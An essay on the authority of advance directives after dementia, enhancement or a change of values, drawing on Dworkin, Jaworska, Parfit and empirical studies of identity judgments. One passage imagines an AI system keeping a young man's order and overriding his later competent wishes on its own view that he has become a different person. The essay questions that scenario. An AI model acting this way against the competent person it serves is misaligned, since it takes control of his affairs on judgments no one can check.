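Dworkin's case depends on the claims that Margo has lost the capacity for autonomy and that she can no longer form critical interests. Jaworska disputes both in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). Dworkin described autonomy as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self. Jaworska later wrote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this combines the ability to hold values with the ability to work out how to act on them. Alzheimer's disease can destroy the ability to work out how to act while the person still holds values. A woman in the middle stages may still care deeply about her family, even though her short-term memory is too poor for her to arrange to see them.

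Dworkin thinks a woman who can't run her own life has lost her authority over it. Jaworska disagrees, arguing that what the woman values still has authority and that her carers should help her act on it. Suppose she once refused life-prolonging treatment because she valued independence above everything, but has since forgotten about independence and now cares about being with her daughter. Jaworska would let her present attachment to her daughter override the earlier refusal.

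Carter lists the features by which Jaworska distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. People who value something think they are right to value it, their sense of their own worth is tied to it, and its importance to them doesn't depend on what they will experience. A patient can want a biscuit without valuing anything, but one who is ashamed of having been unkind to her nurse plainly values kindness, even if she couldn't say how it fits into the story of her life.

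Carter suggests Dworkin could reply that values formed in dementia aren't genuine. If someone announced strange new values while on a powerful hallucinogen, nobody would hold her to them the next day, and dementia alters the mind too. But this comparison has the same weakness as the example of the deranged Witness. The drug, unlike dementia, wears off, and the person can then disown what she said.

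Seana Shiffrin's 2004 response to Dworkin, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets it, sets a lower threshold. She thinks that much of the point of autonomy is to control one's own experience by making choices. A patient who turns down a bath or picks out a blue cardigan is exercising her will, which deserves protection whether or not any values underlie the choice. A defender of Dworkin can agree that such choices matter and still insist that expressing a conviction about how to live matters in a different way.

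Suppose that four people with dementia have each signed a refusal of life-saving treatment, and that each now seems to want to live or at least to be enjoying life. The three views would give authority to different things:

| Patient | Dworkin | Jaworska | Shiffrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes stable choices that are in character | Present wishes | Present wishes | Present wishes |
| Cares about her family but is too confused to act on it | Directive | Present values | Present choices |
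| Accepts some things and pushes others away, but seems to value nothing | Directive | Directive, unless her interest in survival outweighs it | Present choices |
| Feels comfort but no longer chooses anything | Directive | Directive, unless her interest in survival outweighs it | Directive, since she has no will to set against it |

Dresser would look at how much each patient enjoys and takes part in life rather than draw a line of this kind, so even the last patient might have a claim to treatment.

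It isn't clear whether Margo fits Jaworska's view or Shiffrin's. She painted the same picture every day, but we can't tell from the retellings of Firlik's account whether she took pride in it or would have minded if someone had thrown it away. If she would have minded, she valued her painting in Jaworska's sense. If painting was only a pleasant way to pass the morning, she was making the sort of choices Shiffrin would protect. A doctor applying either view would have to know the patient much better than a short visit allows.

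### Following authentic preferences

Carter proposes that decision-makers work out what the patient would authentically prefer, going by her settled dispositions now as well as her past decisions, instead of choosing between autonomy and beneficence. Carter sees the beginnings of this idea in Dworkin, whose two arguments both depend on which decision best reflects the real Margo. But Dworkin identified the real Margo with a life of overall coherence, which Carter thinks can't be right. If coherence means sticking to one plan, few people achieve it and many are better off without it. Carter, for example, was once certain that a life without a career in music would be incomplete, but later gave up the idea with no sense of loss. If coherence means only that one can trace how a character developed, dementia doesn't break it, because Margo's happiness is a further development.

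Instead of coherence, Carter uses a test adapted from the philosopher John Christman, who counts a preference as authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it on reflection. Margo can't reflect in this way, so others must do it for her by imagining her as she is now, with only the ability to reflect added. Because Margo is consistently happy, Carter thinks she would be more likely to reject the directive than her present life. Carter therefore thinks doctors should give her a simple, painless treatment that would save her.

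This stretches Christman's account, because he required that the person be able to reflect adequately. It is also unclear which Margo the test imagines, since a Margo who could reflect on her life might start to care about its overall shape again and side with her directive. Carter grants that this is conceivable but sets it aside, because Margo will never be free of dementia and shows no sign of any such concern. That reply isn't wholly convincing, because the test already depends on reflection that Margo will never carry out. It seems arbitrary to imagine her able to reflect but exclude the concerns that might come with that ability.

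The proposal is more persuasive about directives that give reasons. Suppose Margo had refused resuscitation partly to avoid a long life with dementia, and partly because it is violent and unlikely to work on a frail person. By Carter's test, the first reason no longer reflects what she wants, but nothing suggests that she has stopped minding painful treatment with little chance of success, so doctors should still not resuscitate her. If someone had refused a treatment because it was likely to leave her incontinent, doctors should respect that refusal too, unless she had since been incontinent without seeming to mind. Carter concludes that anyone who helps a person write a directive should discuss the reasons with them. Dworkin's followers could also adopt this advice, because the reasons would help to show whether the writer had foreseen her present situation.

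### What an English court did

*Re PW*, the case of the Jehovah's Witness who wavered over a transfusion, shows how much the theories and the law can differ. Dworkin would probably have upheld Mrs W's signed refusal, because it covered what had happened and he took a patient's contradictory demands as a sign that she had lost the capacity that autonomy protects. Mr Justice Poole did not uphold it. He let words she spoke after losing capacity count against the refusal, which Dworkin's theory does not allow.

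Shiffrin's view helps less than one might expect, because Mrs W exercised her will both to accept blood and to refuse it. On Jaworska's view, her doctors should have asked which answer expressed something she valued. If the geriatrician was wrong to dismiss her talk of peace with Jehovah as a formula, it would have supported withholding the blood because of what Mrs W cared about at 80, rather than what she had signed years before. Giving weight to a patient's present values therefore doesn't always lead to treatment.

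### Ines and the cure

In case B, Ines is 80 and has dementia that her doctors can reverse. At 30 she refused any alteration of her mind. Suppose she is as contented as Margo. Unlike in Margo's case, the choice is not between life and death, and the treatment would restore the capacity that Dworkin's argument is about.

For Dworkin, the answer would depend on whether Ines had this situation in mind when she signed. If she was thinking of memory drugs for healthy people, she never made a decision about a cure for dementia, and precedent autonomy doesn't apply. The English rule on unforeseen circumstances would probably give the same result. Her doctors would then consider her interests, and a woman who so wanted to keep her own mind presumably had a critical interest in getting it back. But if she thought about a cure and ruled it out, Dworkin's four steps apply to her as they do to Margo,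 and the doctors must leave her ill. If it seems perverse to respect autonomy by leaving someone without it, Dworkin could point out that a competent patient who refuses life-saving surgery also gives up her autonomy for good, and that doctors respect her decision.

Critics have questioned whether Dworkin can explain why a cure would be good for anyone. Hershenov (2016), in *Death, Dignity, and Moral Status*, argues that if people's only interests are the critical ones they formed before their illness and the experiential ones they have now, a patient who never formed a wish for a cure and doesn't consciously want one now has no interest in being cured. He believes people also have an interest in healthy functioning simply because of the kind of being they are. To support this, he imagines a scarce serum that could either heal brain-damaged adults or turn healthy kittens into persons, and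 expects everyone to agree that the adults should have it.

Dworkin can answer this objection for most patients. A man who cared about his unfinished book or his grandchildren has a critical interest in recovering, whether or not he ever thought about a cure. The objection is harder to answer for Ines if she explicitly rejected a cure. She is content, so treatment may not serve her experiential interests, and it would go against her known critical interests. Hershenov can say that she would still benefit from being well, but that doesn't settle whether doctors may treat her, because competent people are free to refuse things that would benefit them.

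Dresser's approach seems to favour treatment. At 30 Ines knew little about living with dementia and perhaps nothing about the cure. A decision based only on her future would also have to count the years of competent life ahead of her. Yet the same approach protects Margo's contentment from her earlier wishes, and treatment might end Ines's contentment. She would find that she was 80, that she had lost several years, and that friends had died without her noticing.

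If Ines pushed the syringe away, that gesture would carry some weight on Shiffrin's view, but briefly overriding her will would give her far more control over her life afterwards. For Jaworska, the case would be more serious if Ines had come to value something the cure might take from her, such as a close friendship with another resident she would never have liked before. Her carers would then have to help her pursue a value that might not survive her recovery.

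Carter's argument changes the most. Carter lets doctors ignore what Margo would think without dementia because dementia has no cure, so no such Margo will ever exist. In case B, an Ines without dementia could exist by the end of the month. Her dementia would be like the Witness's delirium, a temporary state from which she could recover and condemn what others had done. Carter's test would then require her doctors to ask what the recovered Ines would think. Her old refusal would again be important evidence of that, so a cure would strengthen the authority of a refusal that Carter would otherwise be ready to set aside.

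At best, however, the treatment would restore Ines as she was just before her illness, not as she was when she signed the refusal at 30. By the time she fell ill, she had lived with the refusal for more than forty years and might have stopped believing in it without telling anyone or even noticing. No one would be better able than the restored Ines to say whether it still stood. In her University of Virginia School of Law lecture, Dresser described substituted judgment as an instruction to decide as the patient would if "miraculously lucid for an interval". The treatment could give Ines such an interval. If it worked only while she kept taking it, her doctors could restore her, ask whether she still refused it, and stop if she told them to.

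Her doctors could not ask her, though, without first doing what she had forbidden. If nothing shows that she ever considered a cure, treating her in order to ask seems a small wrong, if it is one at all, compared with leaving her ill because of a sentence she wrote about something else. The wrong would be much larger if she had considered this possibility and written that nobody should wake her even to ask. Her doctors might still decide to treat her for her own good, but they would not be respecting her autonomy, even if she thanked them afterwards.

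## What if the person has changed but is not impaired?

In case A, Ines is 70 and competent, and she asks for the enhancement she refused at 30. English law lets her new wish replace the old one. But if Margo's earlier convictions can govern her treatment when she no longer holds them, it isn't obvious why Ines's convictions at 30 shouldn't bind her at 70.

Dworkin sided with the earlier Margo because the later one had lost the general capacity to direct her life by her values. Ines still has that capacity. She has given up some of the values she held at 30, but people use the capacity to revise their values as well as to follow them. Dworkin also held that a directive lapses if its maker changes her mind while competent. His argument therefore gives the Ines of 30 no authority over the Ines of 70. Its implications are less clear if the later self is more capable than the earlier one, as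 she might be after enhancement.

### Does the abler self decide?

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains views like Dworkin's, a person whose abilities have dropped below some threshold may be governed by her earlier self, because that self had "superior capacities". The word "superior" suggests that the abler self decides, but the threshold suggests that anyone above a minimum decides for herself, however much abler she once was. We can't tell from Margo's case which reading is right, because the earlier Margo was both the abler of the two and the only one above the minimum.

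Ordinary ageing already makes the comparison difficult. At 70 Ines may learn more slowly than she did at 30 but judge people better, and nobody knows how to weigh these changes against each other. Suppose the comparison favoured the younger Ines, perhaps because a concussion in her fifties left her a little slower but still able to run her life. Her doctors would then have to hold her to what she thought before the accident. Defenders of directives don't usually want this, since they give the earlier self authority only after a general loss of capacity.

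Enhancement strengthens the case against letting the abler self decide. Suppose that at 70 Ines takes a drug that greatly improves her reasoning but stops working after five years. While it works, she signs an instruction that her doctors must find her a replacement and give it to her whatever she says, because her ordinary self will be too dull to see the point. At 75 she is back to normal, in good health, and refuses the replacement. If the abler self decides, the doctors should treat her refusal as Dworkin would treat Margo's wish to live. Yet Ines understands her choice as well as most people who refuse an operation. We should stop comparing the abilities of the earlier and later selves. Dworkin's argument doesn't need that comparison, because requiring a minimum level of capacity is enough to explain what he says about dementia.

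It counted against Margo that she could no longer weigh any decision against her values. An ordinary person can, so Ines's case would differ even if enhancement put her as far above her ordinary self as the healthy Margo stood above the ill one. The harder problem is that the minimum might rise if most people took such drugs and medical choices became more complicated to match. An unenhanced patient might then struggle to follow those choices, and her doctors might come to see her much as doctors now see someone with moderate dementia. English law offers some protection, since a person lacks capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain causes the difficulty. That protection would last as long as people still thought of an ordinary mind as unimpaired.

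A later self could also have a claim based on what she knows, whatever her abilities. Walsh argues in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that philosophers are wrong to give decisive weight to the preferences people have when their dementia begins. Persad (2020) explains in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience* that Walsh's challenge to Dworkin draws on L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which people can't properly imagine until they have had it and which changes what they care about. The idea seems to suit enhancement better than dementia. A patient with severe dementia can't compare her present life with her old one, but an enhanced Ines could, because she would remember living without the enhancement. At 30, she was guessing about life with it.

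Ines's experience would be good evidence on some points, such as whether a sharper memory makes old griefs harder to bear. But Persad concludes that the reasons to honour many directives still hold in Paul's framework, and as with Margo, much depends on why the person refused. Enjoying a better mind would not disprove the belief that people should live with the minds they were born with, though Ines would still be free to give it up.

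### Is she still the same person?

The argument so far has assumed that the same woman holds both views. Some philosophers doubt that someone always remains the same person after a great enough change. These doubts started with Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Beck's *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), Parfit's central claim is that a person's identity over time is nothing more than psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of psychological connectedness. Two moments in a life are connected if, for instance, someone at the later moment remembers the earlier one, still acts on intentions formed then, or has kept the same beliefs and character.

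At 70, Ines might remember little about being 30. But she remembers a good deal about being 60, at 60 she remembered a good deal about being 50, and so on. This chain of strong connections makes her continuous with her younger self, even though she is only weakly connected to her. Parfit said the same of himself. Beck notes that Parfit could remember very little of what he had experienced twenty years before writing the book.

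The Scottish pupils' ratings at 14 hardly predicted their ratings at 77, but this doesn't confirm that connectedness fades, because the correlations measured how far pupils kept their rank on traits such as conscientiousness. A man could fall from the most conscientious in his class to the least and still remember his schooldays clearly and be married to a girl he met at school. Nobody has tried to measure connectedness, and it isn't clear how one would weigh a memory against a belief.

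Parfit argued that because connectedness is one of our reasons for caring about our own futures, it isn't irrational to care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow, provided the reason is the weaker connection and not the date. But he thought that harming one's later self could still be morally wrong. He imagined a boy who takes up smoking and hardly cares that it may kill him painfully fifty years later, because he regards that sick man rather as he regards his friends' elderly parents. Parfit argued that we should then judge what the boy does to the man as we would judge harming somebody else. Future selves can't vote or defend themselves, so he thought morality had to protect their interests. A thirty-year-old who tried to prevent herself from ever using a remedy would be open to the same criticism, although missing out on a sharper memory is a much smaller harm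 than dying of lung cancer.

In 1986 Dresser objected to directives on the grounds of psychological identity. If dementia changes someone's psychology drastically enough, the patient may be a new individual, and her predecessor's wishes would then be no basis for deciding how to treat her. The objection is hard to apply to real patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it works best if the new individual is still a person, because letting one person take over another's affairs would plainly violate the second one's rights. It adds that some people doubt whether dementia ever produces a different person who is still a person. Radical enhancement might produce one. If a procedure left Ines with new memories, new aims and a new temperament, the result would be somebody fully able to object to a stranger's instructions, and the objection would fit her case better than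 the dementia cases it was devised for.

Other philosophers have tried to defend the directive's authority even if the patient is a new individual. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed in 1990 that a person has "something like a property right" over a successor who is no longer a person, comparable to the control people have over what happens to their own corpses. The comparison is uncomfortable because a patient with dementia, unlike a corpse, may feel a great deal. Even if the proposal works for dementia, it gives the Ines of 30 no authority over an enhanced successor, because Buchanan and Brock accepted that controlling the treatment of a successor who is a person would violate her rights.

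Jeff McMahan reached similar results without claiming that anyone is replaced. In *The Ethics of Killing* he argued that the same individual survives dementia, but that prudential concern, the special concern people have for themselves, should weaken as psychological ties weaken. A woman about to develop severe dementia would then have little prudential reason to care about the patient she will become, whose interests would be almost as separate from hers as a stranger's. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* (Ott, 2009) quotes McMahan's case of a woman in the first stages of Alzheimer's disease who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work and would find it horribly degrading to live on with dementia. McMahan sided with her directive because he thought that her earlier self was the "higher" one, rational and autonomous, and that its interests belonged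 to the longer and more unified part of her life.

Ott objects that McMahan's position is inconsistent, because a weak connection between the patient and the woman who signed should reduce the directive's authority along with everything else. McMahan might answer that his argument rests on the importance of the earlier life, not on its connection to the patient. But if the person has been enhanced, that argument could favor the later self. If Ines accepted enhancement at 70 and lived to 150, the later part of her life would be longer, and perhaps more rational and unified too. McMahan's ranking also settles only conflicts with a patient who is no longer a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the later self is a person, her rights require that her own interests control her treatment, and a weak connection with her past strengthens her position.

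David DeGrazia replied to McMahan that people can strengthen their concern for a later self by the way they understand their lives. If a woman sees her future dementia as a true stage in her story, she has reason to care strongly about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as odd, because it makes a requirement of rationality partly a matter of choice. Including a stranger in your autobiography does not give you reason to feel prudential concern for them. In any case, DeGrazia's reply would be of little use to Ines at 30. She refused alteration because she did not want to become that sort of person, and if she says the altered woman would not be her, she leaves that woman out of her story.

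Her position is difficult on any of these views. If the altered woman is still Ines, she has changed her mind, as competent people are entitled to do. If she is somebody else, Ines has no more right to direct her treatment than a neighbour's. Views on which the two are partly the same person don't obviously help, since weaker ties give the earlier self a weaker claim to speak for the later one. The earlier Ines might have a stronger claim if somebody had made her a promise.

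### The young Russian and his wife

In Parfit's best-known example of a changed person, which involves no illness or medicine, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing, and of the man who asks her to revoke the document as a corrupted later self. She promises. In middle age, after losing his ideals, he asks her to revoke it and says that he releases her from her promise.

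Most people would normally think the middle-aged Russian can cancel the promise made to him. Parfit agreed that when nothing clouds a person's judgment, he can always release someone from a promise made to him, whatever it contained. He gave the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The case is different for a friend who has promised never to hand over a smoker's cigarettes, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment when he begs for one. The Russian is sane and wants to keep his land.

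Parfit suggested that the wife might still be bound by her promise, because she made it to the young man and the young man is gone. No one can cancel a promise to someone who has died, such as a promise to look after his children, because only he could have cancelled it. She loved the young man, and she might feel that doing as her husband asks would betray him. Parfit claimed only that she could plausibly see it this way, and that talk of successive selves would then express more of the truth, as she saw it, than saying that her husband was the same person as before.

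Beck accepts Parfit's assumptions for the sake of argument and tries to show that they don't support Parfit's conclusion. If only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it, by the same reasoning one self can't commit another. Yet the young Russian has committed another self by giving away land that the older man will inherit. He was entitled to give away only what his own self would come to own, and that self will no longer exist when the land is inherited. People do bind others' inheritances by writing wills, but they are disposing of property they already have, and the young man didn't yet own the land.

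Beck also asks about the wife. About twenty years have passed, and Parfit himself said that connectedness weakens greatly over that time. If the years have made the husband a new self, they have probably made her one too, in which case she is no longer bound by what the young woman promised. She can sign the revocation if she is still the Russian's wife, but perhaps she isn't. She married by making a vow, so if the man she made it to has in effect died, she is his widow, and nobody is left whose consent could revoke the document.

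The point about the widow is partly a joke, and Parfit could avoid it, since people can also promise to be faithful to each other's later selves. Beck's most serious criticism is that the older man lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, projects and traits of character, and his wife made her promise to the whole man, socialism included. If enough connection remains for her to be somewhat bound, enough remains for him to be somewhat entitled to release her. Beck says it is unclear whether these cancel out. They might not, because she has kept her ideals and he hasn't. But on this view the older man can at least partly release her, so her promise can't be treated simply as a promise to a dead man.

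It also matters who would gain. If the wife refuses, thousands of peasants will own the fields they work, and many readers probably want her to refuse for that reason alone. By contrast, holding Ines to her refusal of enhancement would give nobody any land, and the burden would fall on her own mind and body.

Suppose that the young man had entrusted the document to an AI system instead of his wife, with the same instruction never to consent. This would remove some of Beck's difficulties, since the AI might keep the instruction word for word for twenty years and would not be married to him. But if a company replaced the model every year, the system could change far more than the wife did in twenty years. If a promise carries forward through connectedness, it would be unclear whether each new version was bound by an earlier version's promise. The company could settle this by programming every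 version to keep the instruction. That would secure the young man's control over the land, but it wouldn't show that he had a right to that control.

The AI would also lack the love for the young man that makes the wife's refusal understandable. Parfit described her sense of commitment as partly a truth about her feelings. Without such feelings, the AI has only the young man's standing order, and it is in much the same position as the general's troops when the second order arrives. To disobey the older man, it would have to conclude that he was no longer the person who gave the first order. It might have talked with him every day for twenty years and still be unable to identify a date on which the young man ceased to exist. Parfit held that there are no fixed criteria for deciding when to speak of a new self. A wife who says that her husband is gone is describing her own marriage, and other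 people can dispute it with her. If software reached the same conclusion, a competent man would lose control of his property even though no fact could confirm that the software was right.

### Changes for the better and for the worse

In a reversed version of the story, a young landowner despises the peasants, fears that he will grow soft, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. In middle age he becomes a socialist and asks her to release him from the promise. Few people would want her to refuse out of loyalty to his younger self. His ideals have changed as much as the first Russian's, so if the two cases feel different, it must be because we approve of one change and not the other.

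Experiments suggest that many people do judge this way. *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity* (Earp, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies in which participants read about someone who has changed and say whether he is still the same person. Changes in moral character mattered more than changes in any other part of the mind, including memory, and people tended to see a change for the worse as a greater threat to identity than a change for the better. A study of real families found a similar pattern. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often alters moral behaviour, were more likely to see the patient as a different person than relatives of patients with Alzheimer's disease were.

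In 2016, Kevin Tobia tested whether these judgments affect what people think someone is entitled to. His experiment comes closest to the situation of a changed but competent person. A man enrols in a research study and then has an accident that makes him morally better in one version and morally worse in the other. He then wants the researchers to destroy the data they have collected from him. Participants tended to think that the improved man still had the right to withdraw his data and that the worse man did not.

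Vilius Dranseika and colleagues repeated the study in several countries in 2021 and added a group of lawyers. The lawyers were also influenced by whether the man had changed for better or worse, but overall they tended to regard him as the same person either way, and they were more willing than the public to let him withdraw when he had changed for the worse. Earp and colleagues describe the public's attitude as paternalistic. That attitude would be alarming as a general rule, because a research subject who became cruel or selfish would lose the right to withdraw, which protects every subject. The lawyers may have been thinking that rights do not normally depend on good character.

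The same thing could happen with judgments about enhancement. Earp and colleagues imagine a sexist society that expects a good woman to be submissive, so its members think that raising someone's intelligence and agency threatens a woman's identity more than a man's. They might sincerely say that an enhanced woman was no longer herself when they meant that they disliked what she had become. If Ines's brother complains that she isn't the sister he knew, it is worth asking whether he would say so if she had become more patient with him.

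In another study, described by Earp and colleagues, participants read about a happy patient with late-stage dementia whose directive refused treatment for an easily curable illness. Almost everyone who thought that she was still her "true self", meaning the person she really was deep down, said that the doctors should ignore the directive. According to Buchanan, Brock and Dworkin, a directive has the most authority when the patient is still the same individual. But the participants seem to have reasoned that if she is still herself, she can still change her mind.

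Toomey, Lewis and colleagues, in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, asked 1,445 Americans about a patient with Alzheimer's disease who had caught a fatal but treatable illness. The patient was a stranger called Robin, the participant's best friend, or the participant in old age. Participants first said what they or their friend would want, or read what Robin wanted. They then watched a 30-second time-lapse film of nature, meant to suggest the passing of years. Finally, they learned that the patient, now in their seventies and badly confused, wanted the opposite. The table gives the share of participants who followed the later wish.

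| Patient | Refused before, wants treatment now | Wanted treatment before, refuses now |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Participant's own future self | 59% | 54% |

Most participants therefore let a confused patient overrule decisions the same patient had made while competent, contrary to the orthodox view in medical ethics. They were stricter with themselves. Of those who had said they would refuse treatment, 41 per cent would hold their own future self to the refusal, while only 22 per cent would hold a stranger to one. They were also less inclined to think their own future self would still be their true self. Toomey and colleagues suggest that people know their own values directly and can see how far the imagined patient has departed from them, but have to guess at other people's values. Whatever the explanation, someone who signs a refusal is likely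 to take it more seriously than the people who will have to carry it out.

If people defer this much to a patient with dementia, they would presumably defer at least as much to a healthy woman of 70 who had reconsidered. But Tobia's results suggest that the deference may depend on approval, and the Alzheimer's study wasn't designed to separate the two. To make the stories believable, Toomey and colleagues described the patient who now wanted treatment as generally happy and the one who now refused it as generally depressed. Participants judged the happy patient to be the true self more often than the depressed one, 75 per cent against 59, which may mean only that they found happiness more natural. The study also covered a single life-or-death decision, the earlier wish wasn't in writing, and the participants were an online sample aged about 50 or under who had to imagine being old.

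Polls can't decide whose wish should count, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge. They argue only that consistent judgments deserve some weight unless there is reason to distrust where they come from. There is reason here, because a rule that a person loses her rights when others think she has changed for the worse would give the most control over her to the people who disapprove of her most.

### Stimulation on and off

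Doctors can already alter some patients' moods and judgment by adjusting deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send a current to a chosen region of the brain. They use it most often to treat Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a man of 62 who became manic three years after electrodes were placed in his subthalamic nucleus, a small region involved in controlling movement. A mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and became mentally incompetent. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he recovered his insight and judgment, but his Parkinson's disease became much worse.

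No setting gave him both a clear mind and mobility. He could be clear-headed but confined to bed, or move reasonably well but be manic, and he chose to be able to move. Since the stimulation made him incompetent, his choice could carry authority only if he made it with the stimulation turned down. He would then have chosen, while thinking clearly, to become manic, much as Ines might have chosen enhancement in order to think better. Dworkin's argument supports following that choice, because only one of his two states was above the minimum.

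Philosophers have disagreed about why his decision deserved respect. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, reports that Felicitas Kraemer based the importance of such a patient's decisions on authenticity, while Walter Glannon discussed the case in terms of autonomy. The two can differ, because a patient might feel most like himself in the state that destroys his judgment. Richter considers the disagreement somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer's conclusions rest on the testimony of a single patient.

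Mania of this severity is unusual. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* gives an estimate of 4 per cent for hypomania, a milder form, after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Feeling changed without being ill seems much more common. Earp and colleagues summarise a study of 29 patients with Parkinson's disease. Most moved better and reported a better quality of life, but about two-thirds felt estranged from themselves in some way, and 17 of the 24 married couples came into conflict. By contrast, some patients who had stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder said it had brought them back to themselves. It would be strange to decide who has authority on the basis of these feelings, because a man who feels estranged from himself can usually still manage his money and refuse an operation.

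### Ines and her altered values

In case E, Ines accepted a partial enhancement on condition that her doctors would restore her if it altered her values. It did, and she now refuses to be restored. Suppose the enhancement comes from an implant that her doctors could turn off, and that she was devoted to her family and a small circle of friends before the operation. She now cares mainly about mathematics, sees her family only at Christmas, and finds nothing wrong with this.

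Ines's case looks like the Parkinson's patient's, but the solution to his doesn't work for hers. His doctors could tell which of his two states should decide because he was competent in only one. Ines is competent in both. She asks her doctors to leave the implant on, but if it were off, she would presumably ask them to leave it off. In case B, she could answer only if she were temporarily cured. Here, turning off the implant to ask her would only give her doctors a second answer, and they would have to do it against her competent refusal.

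The views about identity all protect her as she is now. If she is the same person who set the condition, she can withdraw it. If the implant has made her somebody new, turning it off to bring back her predecessor would end the new person's existence, or do something close to it, and the predecessor's instruction could hardly authorise that. This second description would also mean that the operation had ended the life of the woman who signed the consent form, which is an unwelcome conclusion for the doctors.

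Her earlier self still has a fair complaint, because if her doctors now do nothing, they will have got her permission with a promise they didn't keep. But it isn't clear that the broken promise gives them a right to alter her brain by force. A surgeon who broke an agreement with a patient would owe her an apology and perhaps compensation, but still couldn't operate on her again without her consent. The doctors were at fault if they promised something that would depend on her agreement after she had changed.

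A better argument for turning off the implant is that it produced the refusal. Richter discusses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a good person is brainwashed into doing something terrible. She acts on her own beliefs and desires, but most people would not hold her morally responsible. If the implant caused Ines's love of mathematics and her indifference to her family, one could argue that the refusal is not really hers. But competence does not usually depend on where a person's values came from. Few people arrive at their values by reasoning, so requiring them to do so would invalidate most refusals.

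The history does give her doctors a reason to check carefully whether she can question her new values. The manic patient was probably energetic and sure of himself, but his judgment was gone. An implant could do similar damage to judgment in a narrower area. Ines might solve problems she could never have solved before, yet be unable to take seriously any reason for turning the implant off, as some people with anorexia can discuss anything except their weight. She would then be below the minimum for this one decision, and her earlier request would again be the best guide. If she can explain why she once cared so much about keeping her old values, feel some of the force of those reasons, and say what she would now lose by going back, her doctors don't have this reason to follow the earlier request.

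They should be wary of judging this by how they feel about the result. Tobia's participants might well decide that Ines was no longer herself if she had become less loving, but was still herself if she had become more loving. Her family will find the first conclusion easy to accept. The test must be one she could fail even after a change everybody liked. If the implant had made her generous and unable to consider stopping, her relatives would probably be delighted, but she would be no more fit to refuse restoration than if it had made her cold.

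Ines and her doctors could have avoided some of the difficulty by agreeing, before the operation, to run the implant for a month, turn it off for a month, and ask her at each stage whether she wanted to go on. If she kept her memories, in the second month she would know what the enhanced life had been like, and her opinion of it would be worth more than her earlier guess. The plan would need her consent each time, and at the end of the first month she might refuse to have the implant turned off. But if her values had shifted a little during that month, she might also have realized, while she still cared, what a year would do.

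If Ines has already had the implant for years and passes the test, her doctors should leave it on. The outcome therefore depends on what she values when she is asked. If the battery failed overnight and her old values returned, she could refuse a new battery, and the doctors would have to respect that too, whatever she had told them the day before, when the implant was still working.

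## Can people bind their own competent future selves?

In the cases so far, Ines's doctors have had to follow her current wishes as long as she is competent. In case D she tried to prevent this at 30 by adding the words "refuse me even if I ask", and at 70 she asks. An English court would disregard those words, but that doesn't settle whether they should carry any weight. People often bind their later selves. A gambler may tell a casino not to let him play beyond a certain point, for example, and few would criticise the casino for turning him away.

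### Five minutes on social media

Pettigrew works through a small example. At 1:00, after a morning's work, a man would like to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty, and that this wish will disappear when he logs off. His preferences, from best to worst, run as follows:

| Time | If he logs on | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Five minutes, none, thirty | Five minutes, none, thirty |
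| 1:05 | Thirty minutes, five, none | Five minutes, none, thirty |
| 1:31 | Five minutes, none, thirty | Five minutes, none, thirty |

If he does what he prefers at each moment, he logs on, stays for thirty minutes, and ends up with the outcome he ranked last at 1:00 and ranks last again at 1:31. If he foresees this, he won't log on at all, and will get only his second choice. To do better, he has to act earlier. At 12:59 he can install an app that logs him off after five minutes. Suppose five minutes is worth 10 to him, none is worth 6 and thirty is worth 0. The app raises the most he can expect from 6 to 10, so he should install it if the trouble of doing so amounts to less than 4.

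He could also resolve at 1:00 to log off at 1:05, and then do so. Some decision theorists think rationality requires him to keep his resolution. Pettigrew objects that, by the same rule, a person who adopted a plan for her whole life would be irrational ever to form a new preference and act on it.

The app looks reasonable partly because the wish it frustrates is so brief, and partly because it did not produce the man's later approval. As the bottom row of the table shows, he will be glad of a five-minute limit at 1:31 whether or not he got his way at 1:05. The man in Pettigrew's other example, whose government manipulated him into adopting a child, was glad only because the manipulation had worked.

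Now suppose the new wish lasts, so that at 1:31 and for years afterwards the man prefers long sessions online and can explain what he gets from them. The app still does what he wanted at 1:00, but no later self will thank him for it, and the one who has to live with the limit will resent it. Calling him addicted would be a further claim about his judgment, which the change in his preferences doesn't establish.

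Pettigrew observes that people readily side with the earlier preference in cases of temptation, but not when a profound life change has given someone a lasting new preference. A man who helps run an evening club for disabled adults may know that, if he adopts a child, he will want to spend those evenings at home. It would be odd for him to arrange beforehand to have someone force him to go to the club every week until the child grows up. He might ask himself which set of preferences he would prefer to have, but Pettigrew points out that his answer would probably change too.

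### A promise that others must keep

Unlike the app, which needs no judgment, a Ulysses contract depends on other people to decide which wish to follow when the moment comes. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates in the Odyssey know which Ulysses to trust. Their task was fairly easy because, unlike hospital staff, they knew in advance when the influence on him would start and end. The song began at a known place and would stop once they had rowed past.

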